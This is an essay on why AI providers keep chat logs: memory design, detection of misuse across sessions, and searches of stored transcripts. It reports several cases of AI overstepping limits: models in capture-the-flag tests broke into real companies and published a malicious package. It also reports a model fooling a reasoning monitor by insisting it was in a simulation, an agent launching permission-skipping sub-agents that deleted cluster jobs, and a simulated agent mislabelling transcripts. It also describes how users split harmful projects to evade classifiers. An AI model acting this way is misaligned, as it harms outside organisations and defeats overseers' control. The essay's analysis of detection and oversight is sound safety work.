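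Compartments separate memories from different parts of a user's life. Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT offers a project-only setting that stops memory from passing into or out of the project. If the nurse discussed her treatment in such a project, an assistant helping with her lease outside it wouldn't have that information. But she has to set up the project before the sensitive conversation and repeat any facts she needs in both places. ChatGPT's locked chats can use general memory, but new messages add nothing to it while the lock is on.

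Compartments can't separate necessary facts from unnecessary ones when both belong to the same subject, as in GPT-5's problem with the financial aid office. They also don't protect the nurse from the provider or a court, because the provider stores every compartment.

Keeping memory on the user's device gives some protection from both. Ghost, a proposal from the Dublin hackathon, is a browser extension that warns people before they post something revealing. It keeps its profile of the user and an encrypted log entirely on the device. Another proposal would let users decide which data an agent may have and for what purpose, and would block other requests or answer them with made-up data.

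An assistant that keeps its memory on the user's device but runs its model in the cloud still has to send the relevant facts with each question. The provider may log those facts, though it would receive only a few at a time and not the whole profile. Storing memory on the device is also less convenient, because a user who loses her phone without a backup loses the memory too, and an always-on agent can't reach the memory while the phone is off.

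Storage encrypted under the user's key doesn't tie memory to one device, but software can't search or summarise text it can't decrypt. Claude's chat search, for instance, doesn't work for businesses that hold their own keys. A background process like OpenAI's would be even harder to combine with such a key, because it runs while the user is away. Either the provider's machines can use the key during that time, which weakens the protection, or the profile isn't updated until she unlocks her chats. Confidential inference might avoid this choice by processing the chats inside sealed hardware.

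### Memory as a safeguard

Another argument for memory is safety. The nurse's question about a dangerous dose of a sedative is routine in her job. But if she wrote two days earlier that she couldn't see a way to carry on, the assistant should answer much more carefully, and it needs some record of the earlier chat to do so. OpenAI's safety summaries are based on this argument.

A similar argument applies to threats against other people. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such endings. To do that, OpenAI has to keep at least a count of those endings from one chat to the next.

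Neither use needs a full profile. The count is a single number, and a note about suicide risk can be one sentence that expires after a few weeks. A richer memory might make the assistant less careful. On health questions, the models Pulipaka and colleagues tested deferred to the user's recorded beliefs in 89% of cases on average. If the nurse's profile included her belief that a drink before work steadies her hands, the model might agree with her when it should warn her.

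A safety note can also be wrong, and a mistaken note does more harm the longer it is kept. If an assistant mistook a crime novelist's research for a real plan, the novelist could get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why. Letting users see such notes would help them correct mistakes, but it would also show someone planning violence what had led to the note.

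## What stored conversations add to misuse detection

Providers compare conversations to catch people who use a model to write malware, run frauds or develop weapons, and they give this as their main reason for keeping logs. Some of this detection needs a record of earlier requests, but the record doesn't always have to be the full text.

### Judging one request or many

The simplest detector reads a request, scores it for harm, blocks it if the score is too high and keeps nothing. OpenAI's safety systems for zero data retention (ZDR) customers already evaluate each interaction separately in this way. That is enough when a request is openly harmful, such as one for working ransomware, because the user's earlier requests make little difference.

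Cross-session detection usually links requests by account. According to The Next Web, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can spot it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may point to a cyberattack. They may also come from a tester the company hired to find weaknesses, so the pattern is a reason to look further but doesn't prove an attack.

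Laboratory experiments suggest that the extra context from stored conversations helps detect misuse. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse, then had a weaker model break them into innocent-looking parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the original questions but 42% of the parts. GPT-5 answered 1% of the original questions and 48% of the parts.

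The researchers then measured each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, Meta's free safety classifier, scored only 0.60 when given the parts one at a time, and 0.76 after training on similar examples. The researchers next kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and gave them to a model together. Llama Guard improved only to 0.79, but a larger model went from 0.71 to 0.86. A longer history therefore helps little if the detector can't interpret it. False alarms also rose considerably when most of a harmful user's requests were innocent.

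In *Magnet* (2026), Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 test histories. One assessed each session separately. Another selected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and assessed them together, a method based on Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026). Their own detector, Magnet, used a checklist to track what the model had already given the user. The counts in this table are calculated from their published rates.

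| Detector | What it carries forward | Attacks caught, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | Nothing | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | A checklist for each user | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Looking across sessions caught at least 46 more attacks, a large gain. Magnet caught five more than the compressed history did, which is too small a difference to show which of the two is better. The attacks covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and a home-made incendiary weapon, and each attacker used a single account.

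Magnet falsely flagged six of the 168 harmless histories in the test, or 3.6%. If a provider had a million users and ten of them were attackers, a detector with Magnet's rates would catch seven or eight attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. The rate for ordinary users should be lower, because the harmless histories in the test included failed attacks, which are harder to tell from real ones. But even at 0.1%, the detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people. A company can't reasonably ban everyone it flags, so it needs a way to check, and the most obvious one is to read the conversations.

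### Abuses that show in the pattern

After a model blocks a request, the user can reword it and try again. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes people who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 tries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A detector that keeps no record of earlier tries can only assess each one separately.

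A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks. A group in Yemen developing guided rockets spread its software work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are all routine business requests. The goods were probably for government and defence customers in Russia, and the manager's own briefings described the plan as a way around European trade controls.

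Stolen credentials can show up as a change in how an account is used. An API key is a code that lets software use a paid account, and a thief can use it under the owner's name and at the owner's expense. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. A request that would be normal for a security firm may be very strange for a florist, but a detector can flag it only if it has some record of the florist's usual requests.

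These logs can protect the customer they belong to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, reports that Anthropic has caught several intruders who used a customer's account or key against that customer's own systems, staff or clients, and that it caught them only by looking across many requests.

In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another, which is a normal technique when the other model's owner agrees to it. Some companies do it secretly by sending millions of questions through fake accounts. Many of the questions are ordinary programming tasks, so the owner has to detect the copying from the number of questions and the links between accounts.

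Fraud and propaganda can also look innocent when each exchange is read alone. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities, who talked to at least 25,000 people on dating apps in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to what they thought were real people. A French advertising firm had Claude rewrite news stories for about 70 fake news sites. Rewriting an article is a common request, but the firm had Claude slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

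### How far back a detector has to look

A made-up example shows how the retention period affects detection. Suppose that the odds of misuse on an account are 1 to 100,000 at the start, meaning one misuser for every 100,000 innocent users. Suppose also that a certain type of request is twice as likely to come from a misuser as from an innocent user, so each one doubles the odds. After n related requests:

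odds = 2^n to 100,000

If a person sends four such requests each week, a detector that keeps nothing stays at odds of 2 to 100,000. A 7-day window contains four requests, which raises the odds to 16 to 100,000, or about 1 in 6,000. The odds never go higher, however long the person continues, because old requests drop out of the window as fast as new ones arrive. A 30-day window contains about 17 requests, which raises the odds to about 131,000 to 100,000, or a 57% chance of misuse.

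Thirty days is enough in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If each request multiplied the odds by 1.5, the detector would need 29 requests, or about seven weeks, to pass even odds. If each multiplied them by four, it would need nine requests, or about 16 days. A better detector can therefore work with a shorter retention period, and a company that asks for 30 days should be able to say how much evidence its detector gets from each request.

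Roughly even odds are also a poor basis for a ban, since 43% of the people banned would be innocent. The detector would need 24 requests and six weeks to reach odds of 99 to 1. A human reviewer might reach those odds sooner by reading the 17 requests, which may contain much more information than the detector used.

The doubling rule can also go badly wrong. Suppose the nurse takes a course in anaesthetics and asks 17 questions about sedatives in a month. The course explains all 17, so the later questions add almost no evidence of misuse. A detector that doubled the odds each time would still put the probability of misuse above 50%. To avoid this, it has to allow for innocent explanations that cover a whole series of requests, which takes more information about her than a count of her requests.

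### Keeping a score instead of the text

The detector in the example could multiply the odds after each request, save the result as a score and delete the text at once. After the seventeenth request, its odds would be 131,000 to 100,000, the same as those of the detector with 30 days of logs. It could also keep updating the score for longer than 30 days, so a company that kept only scores might notice a slow project that a company with a month of transcripts would miss. A thief who stole the scores would see the nurse's high score but not her questions.

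A single score per person is probably not enough, however. A question about sedatives and a question about network security shouldn't add to the same total, so the detector needs at least a separate score for each type of harm. Isak and Dressman argue against running scores altogether. A copy of a login page is harmless if the user is moving a website, but it matters if the same user later asks for a fake password-reset email. A detector that keeps a running score has to score the page when it first appears, before any such request. Their experiment did not include a running score, so it did not test this argument.

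Their alternative doesn't require stored text either. For each kind of attack, experts list the parts an attacker would need. After every session, a model reads the assistant's answers and marks which of those parts the user now has. The system needs to keep only these yes-or-no marks between sessions. The marks add up, but repeated requests for the same part change nothing. The system flags the account when the user has enough of the parts for any one attack.

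Detecting different kinds of abuse requires different records, as this rough comparison suggests. A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a text, which can be used to show that two texts are identical without storing either.

| Abuse | Smallest record likely to reveal it | What the text would add |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a blocked request | A count of blocked requests | Whether the classifier was wrong to block them |
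| Splitting up a project | A checklist of parts | Whether the parts belong to a lawful project |
| Using stolen credentials | Metadata and the account's usual types of request | What the intruder did and whom to warn |
| Copying a model | Request counts and links between accounts | Which abilities the copier wanted |
| Running an influence campaign | Fingerprints of answers, to compare with public posts | Matches for edited posts, and the instructions behind them |

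The text matters much more when somebody has to explain a score. If a provider suspended the nurse's account because her drug score was high, she could say that she was taking a course, but a reviewer who had only the score couldn't check. A reviewer who could read her questions might clear her within a minute. Stored text can therefore also protect innocent users, but the provider doesn't have to be the one storing it. Under the scheme OpenAI previewed in August 2026, business customers keep the text and can choose to share it when they appeal.

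Running a new detector on old conversations also requires their text, because a company can't recalculate the scores without it. Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already described, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. When a company learns of a new kind of attack, it can search any transcripts it still has for earlier cases, but it can't do this if it kept only scores. Transcripts are needed after mistakes too. Anthropic discovered that contractors' traffic had run without its biological classifiers for almost a year, and it had no record of what those classifiers would have flagged. It could check for misuse only because it still had the transcripts.

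This second need is partly temporary. A company could keep the text of conversations while it tests a detector, then keep only the scores once it knows the error rate. But it could then no longer search old conversations for attacks that nobody had thought of at the time.

### What exposed three operations

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated posts on social media, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI linked posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram to the accounts that had generated them, and found that the users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

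Much of the other evidence was public. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) found that the site listed experts who had died before the institute existed, and one living author who hadn't known it was using her name. The institute defended its legitimacy as a think tank.

Stored text was probably necessary here, at least to show who was behind the posts. Fingerprints could have matched any post the users published unchanged, but they would not have revealed the Russian prompts or the instruction to hide them. The public benefit is harder to judge. Most posts had few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

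In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The research, planned at a military institute, would have altered the virus in ways that affected how it spreads and escapes the immune system. That could help people develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic could detect this case from a single request, without a system that looks for patterns across sessions.

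Anthropic couldn't tell what was going on from that request alone. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a ZDR service, which hid the content. But its developers also used Claude for their own programming through accounts outside that service, and in those conversations they referred to the scientists as customers. Anthropic's report suggests that these conversations provided much of the evidence. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through ZDR services.

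This is the best public example of zero retention helping people conceal worrying work. The classifier had blocked every exchange tied to the original requests, so the case doesn't show retention catching what a classifier missed. Many zero-retention agreements also let companies keep flagged text, so the first lead might have survived even without general logs.

The third operation was the largest attempt to copy a model that Anthropic has measured. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. At the peak, more than 3,500 fake accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 each. Many businesses send that many requests, so a single account might not have stood out. The users also added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its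 reasoning so they could save it as training data.

Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of this kind, and tries to trace them to one organisation. Its classifiers can also detect attempts to extract reasoning as the requests arrive. Neither method obviously requires storing a month of transcripts. Saved text may have helped Anthropic identify Alibaba and work out which abilities it wanted to copy, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the link.

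Other investigations started with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows Russian mercenaries, alerted Anthropic to an account that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip that led Anthropic to an account writing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. A tip may come weeks after the conversations it concerns, and by then a company that deletes conversations immediately has nothing left to examine. It could still start saving that account's new conversations, which would expose far fewer people than saving everyone's in advance, but a user who had already finished would escape.

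### How far the evidence goes

The companies that detected the misuse wrote these accounts and chose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Readers don't learn how many investigations ended with an innocent user, or how many abusers went unnoticed. In one case, though, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science. To find the few that worried it, the company had to examine the work of many scientists who were doing nothing unusual.

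The cases also provide little evidence about the customers whose retention terms have changed. Apart from one copying campaign, none of Anthropic's published cases involved the Fable and Mythos models that its 30-day rule covers. This may be partly because the rule took effect only in June 2026 and the models have stronger safeguards in other respects. But the cases mostly show that logs are useful where companies already had them, not that companies must now collect them from everyone.

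Anthropic seems to believe the stronger claim. The Next Web reported that the company expects the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors don't adopt it. A company would be unlikely to take that risk for no reason, although it could still be wrong about how much the logs help.

No provider appears to have published a comparison of misuse detection with and without retention, and researchers outside the companies can't easily make one. According to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), experiments show that people can split a harmful project across sessions, but estimating how often they do it would require private production logs. The paper's proposed defence would itself involve keeping and searching sensitive histories.

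The companies could fill this gap with data they already have. A provider could take confirmed cases, run the same detector on one day, seven days and 30 days of each account's history, and publish how many it caught and how many innocent accounts it flagged. It could repeat the test with scores or checklists in place of text. The results would favour methods similar to those that first found the cases, but would still be much better evidence than a list of successes. If the detector caught nearly as many cases with seven days of history as with 30, the longer period would be hard to justify.

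Retention also helps only if the company can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the case where it can't. If innocent people mostly use established accounts and attackers mostly use new ones, the company can treat new accounts with more suspicion. But if both groups use similar new accounts, any rule that stops more attacks must also block more innocent requests, and collecting more text from each account doesn't solve this problem. Companies can check identities instead, as Anthropic sometimes does when it suspects that an account is being resold. However, a thief can do more harm with a chat history linked to a passport than with the history alone, so better detection can reduce users' privacy even if the company stores no more of their words.

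Determined abusers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without a provider keeping logs. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. The group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude. People who stay with hosted models often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of their work, so one company's logs can show only part of it.

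Driving abusers away can still be worthwhile if the models they move to are weaker. A researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the small open-weight model did little better than guessing on the dangerous questions, but far better with answers from a stronger hosted model. That gap has probably narrowed for anyone with the equipment to run a large model, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025.

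Some abusers move to a less strict service. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The safeguards that deterred them did not rely mainly on stored logs, but a strict retention rule could have the same effect. The drop in the company's own misuse figures would then greatly overstate the benefit to the public.

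## What transcripts reveal about the model's own conduct

Providers also search old conversations for failures of their own models and safeguards. A transcript records the full session, including, for an agent, every action and often the reasoning the model wrote before acting. People often recognise a failure only months later, when they learn from another incident what to look for, and by then they can search only the transcripts that still exist.

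In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs running on the cluster. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but according to the security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. In two other cases, Anthropic had transcripts it could search.

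### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses outside firms to hire people who talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of these people produced roughly 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on any of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* traces this to a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged.

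The outside firms, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic's own Risk Report, quoted by The Next Web, says that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the firms. So Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the gap.

Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic teams using the same system produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful research.

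This result depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous requests. Reading some of the transcripts it classified as harmless would be a limited check. If staff read 300 of them at random and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were dangerous. A million such transcripts could still include almost 10,000 dangerous ones.

Staff read only 92 transcripts in the search, and software handled the rest. But with a 30-day retention period, Anthropic could have checked only the last of the eleven months, or about 12 million exchanges if traffic was steady. Safety scores would not have helped, because the system had not recorded any. Stored text is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the safeguard having worked.

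### Break-ins during safety tests

Anthropic's second search was about what its models had done, whereas the contractor search was mainly about whether people had exploited a broken safeguard.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test attempts in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

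All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

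The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

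Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the transcripts. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model, whose decision to stop had looked encouraging in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. The experiments required the exact text the models had seen, so researchers could not have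 run them from a count or a safety score.

### Stored but unread

Anthropic had the transcripts of these attacks for months without anyone noticing what was in them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. According to the security blogger, the monitor sampled 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents happened. If it sampled whole runs, it had about a 1.4% chance of picking at least one of the seven runs involved. If it sampled individual requests, it would have been more likely to pick something from these long runs, but a single request might not have looked like an attack.

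Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misaligned model. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this because the company noticed these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own. The delay also weakens any argument that storing transcripts is enough for safety. Live monitoring of the tests could have stopped the attacks in January and April. Anthropic has since built live monitors and says they reliably catch this behaviour.

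The saved transcripts also exposed a weakness in another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true. Anthropic learned this before relying on the monitor only because it had a real attack to use as a test.

Outside investigators also need transcripts, since otherwise they have to accept the company's account. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, published a letter complaining that Anthropic had not released its logs. In a follow-up letter, the office asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there turned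 out to be others.

### Company tests, paid contractors and private users

Neither search used the private chats of ordinary customers. In an evaluation run, a model works on a task set by its developer, and Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to customer data. Keeping such records for years therefore threatens few people's privacy. The main exception is information that a model takes from a real organisation during an attack. Anthropic said it would publish only the PyPI transcript for now, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations affected.

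Contractors have more privacy to lose, since they may mention their health or their families. But they are paid to produce text for the company, which can tell them in advance that it will store what they write and can ask them to invent a person rather than talk about themselves. The nurse who asks ChatGPT about drinking before shifts, by contrast, needs to give true details to get useful help, and she has no reason to think of her question as material for a safety investigation.

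The two searches are therefore strong evidence for keeping internal and contractor records, but much weaker evidence for keeping everyone's chats. Anthropic's plans partly reflect this, since two of its steps to expand monitoring don't require customers' conversations. One goal in its Risk Report, quoted by thezvi, is to reach an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, with central logs of all critical activity and AI systems that search them. By the end of August, Anthropic had also extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents.

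The searches also don't explain why Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from customers who use its strongest models. Anthropic says that by April 2, well before either search, it had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. Its stated reasons for the rule are mostly about people misusing the models. Thirty days would also have been too short to find these failures. The earliest of the three incidents it reported in July was about three months old, and the one from January was about seven months old.

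### Failures that only customers would see

The best argument for keeping some customer records is that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. After reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic had the same problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of the runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the researchers couldn't tell what the models would do to a real company.

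A customer's agent could also fail in a way that no tester has thought of. Suppose the nurse asks an agent to find her a treatment programme, and it emails the hospital's personnel department to ask about sick leave and mentions why she needs it. She may find the email and complain, but she couldn't tell whether agents had done the same to other customers.

It is much harder to establish how often such failures occur. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three it studied in depth. It has also described agents that secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud, but these were simulations. Yet a provider that keeps no records of its customers' use would find it hard to show that such things don't happen to them.

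A company doesn't need everyone's records to find out how its model behaves, because a large random sample will probably contain at least one case of any failure that isn't extremely rare. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a project in which METR studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without receiving the raw transcripts. A random sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 83,000 sessions, but only a 22% chance of containing one that occurs once in a million. Somebody also has to recognise the failure, and the sample must include the kinds of customers who encounter it. METR's sample covered only consumer plans, so it could reveal little about agents that run inside businesses.

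### Recording what an agent does

A provider could instead keep a complete record of an agent's actions and much less of what the user wrote. An action log would list each command the agent gave to other software, with the time, the model version, the permissions it had and whether the user approved. For the nurse's agent, the two kinds of record might look like this:

| Event | Full transcript | Action log |
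|---|---|---|
| She asks for help | Her message about drinking before shifts | Time, model version and permissions granted |
| The agent writes to a clinic | The email, with her insurance details | Email sent to an outside organisation; user approved |
| The agent writes to the hospital | The email, and the agent's reasoning | Email sent to her employer; no approval |
| The agent tidies her inbox | The messages it read and deleted | 40 messages deleted; user approved deleting 4 |

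The log would show two likely failures without mentioning alcohol. A similar log would probably have shown which jobs Anthropic's unmonitored agent had selected for deletion, and might have settled whether the agent made a mistake. It would also have been enough to discover the PyPI attack, since creating an account and uploading a package are both actions, but not to work out why Mythos 5 did these things.

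Action logs also miss failures that consist only of words. If an assistant agreed with the nurse that a drink steadies her hands, there would be no action to log. Thezvi similarly objects that Anthropic's internal monitoring concentrates on steps where the model uses a tool, when a model could plan something harmful or try to persuade the user of something between those steps. For an ordinary chatbot, a provider would have to look for such failures in tests, in conversations that users choose to report, or in a sample from people who have agreed to take part.

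An action log can itself reveal a lot. The address of an addiction clinic reveals almost as much about the nurse as her message does, and a web search often repeats the user's own words. The log would have to replace the address with a category, such as "outside organisation", and leave out the search terms. Investigators might then see that the agent had emailed an organisation without approval but not know which one to warn. The user or her employer could keep the full addresses and supply them if something went wrong.

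The agent should not write the log. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The software that carries out the agent's commands could record them instead, in a place the agent can't change. Using another model to remove private details would also carry a risk. In one of Anthropic's simulations, an agent mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Having ordinary software fill in fixed fields would avoid much of this problem.

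Businesses also need a record of which agents their staff are using. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* warns that when a business bans agents, employees adopt them secretly and the business has no data about them. A hospital that offers an approved agent with a limited log may therefore learn more about failures than one that bans agents.

The provider could keep the full text of agents' sessions for a few days, then delete it unless the action log contained something suspicious, such as an email sent without approval. If somebody recognised a new kind of failure seven months later, investigators could still use the action logs to find and count many of the cases, but they could rarely explain them. That loss is reasonable to accept for the nurse's privacy, but deleting transcripts of a company's own test runs would cause the same loss with almost no benefit, because those runs involve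 no private user.

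## When the company itself reports a user

The company that stores a conversation sometimes chooses to report it to the police without being served a warrant or subpoena. Companies are criticized both for reporting too little and for reporting too much. OpenAI banned a user in 2025 without alerting the police, and eight months later that person killed eight people in Canada. In 2026, Anthropic reportedly alerted the police to a Florida woman's threats, and deputies arrested her over writing she treated as a diary.

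### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks for rule-breaking. Automated systems, including classifiers and models that reason about the text, scan what users write and how they behave. When these systems flag a conversation, a trained reviewer examines it along with the surrounding messages and any relevant behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

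If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases go no further, but OpenAI investigates some more deeply and rates the risk against set criteria, consulting mental health experts on difficult ones. It notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It doesn't require the user to have named a target, a weapon and a time, since someone planning an attack may never mention all three to a chatbot.

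Reading more of the conversation makes the reviewer's decision more accurate but exposes more of the user's life. Suppose the nurse writes, after a bad shift, that she could kill her manager. A reviewer who reads the rest of the chat will probably see that she is only venting, but will also find out about her drinking.

Anthropic publishes two slightly different thresholds for disclosing user data. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes both from an article in Tom's Hardware. The company's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", while its report on government requests describes emergency disclosures as involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. A threat to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the first threshold but not the second.

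The second standard resembles an exception in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a US law that restricts when online services may disclose their users' messages. The exception lets a company give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It does not require the company to disclose anything. Congress wrote the act long before today's chatbots existed, so how far it covers them is open to argument.

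### The account OpenAI banned

The attack took place in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. The conversations were about gun violence, but OpenAI judged they did not meet its threshold for referral, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026).

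A longer retention period would not have changed that decision. The detector had worked, and OpenAI knew enough to ban the user. It had to decide whether the conversations justified a call to the police, and a test that requires violence to be imminent will tend to exclude someone whose attack is still eight months away. OpenAI's threshold may have been too high. But nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, or whether their response would have prevented the attack.

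Later reports suggest that the model itself may also have failed. In September 2026 an American journalist published what he said were some of the shooter's chats. In one, ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that the journalist also found ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, and that OpenAI had not yet answered his questions. In November another media report alleged that ChatGPT had given advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, according to *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026).

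These remain allegations. If they are accurate, a model that refused to help would have been a useful safeguard whether or not anyone called the police. According to the November report, some of the violent exchanges also took place in the months before the attack. If any of them came after June 2025, the ban had failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT.

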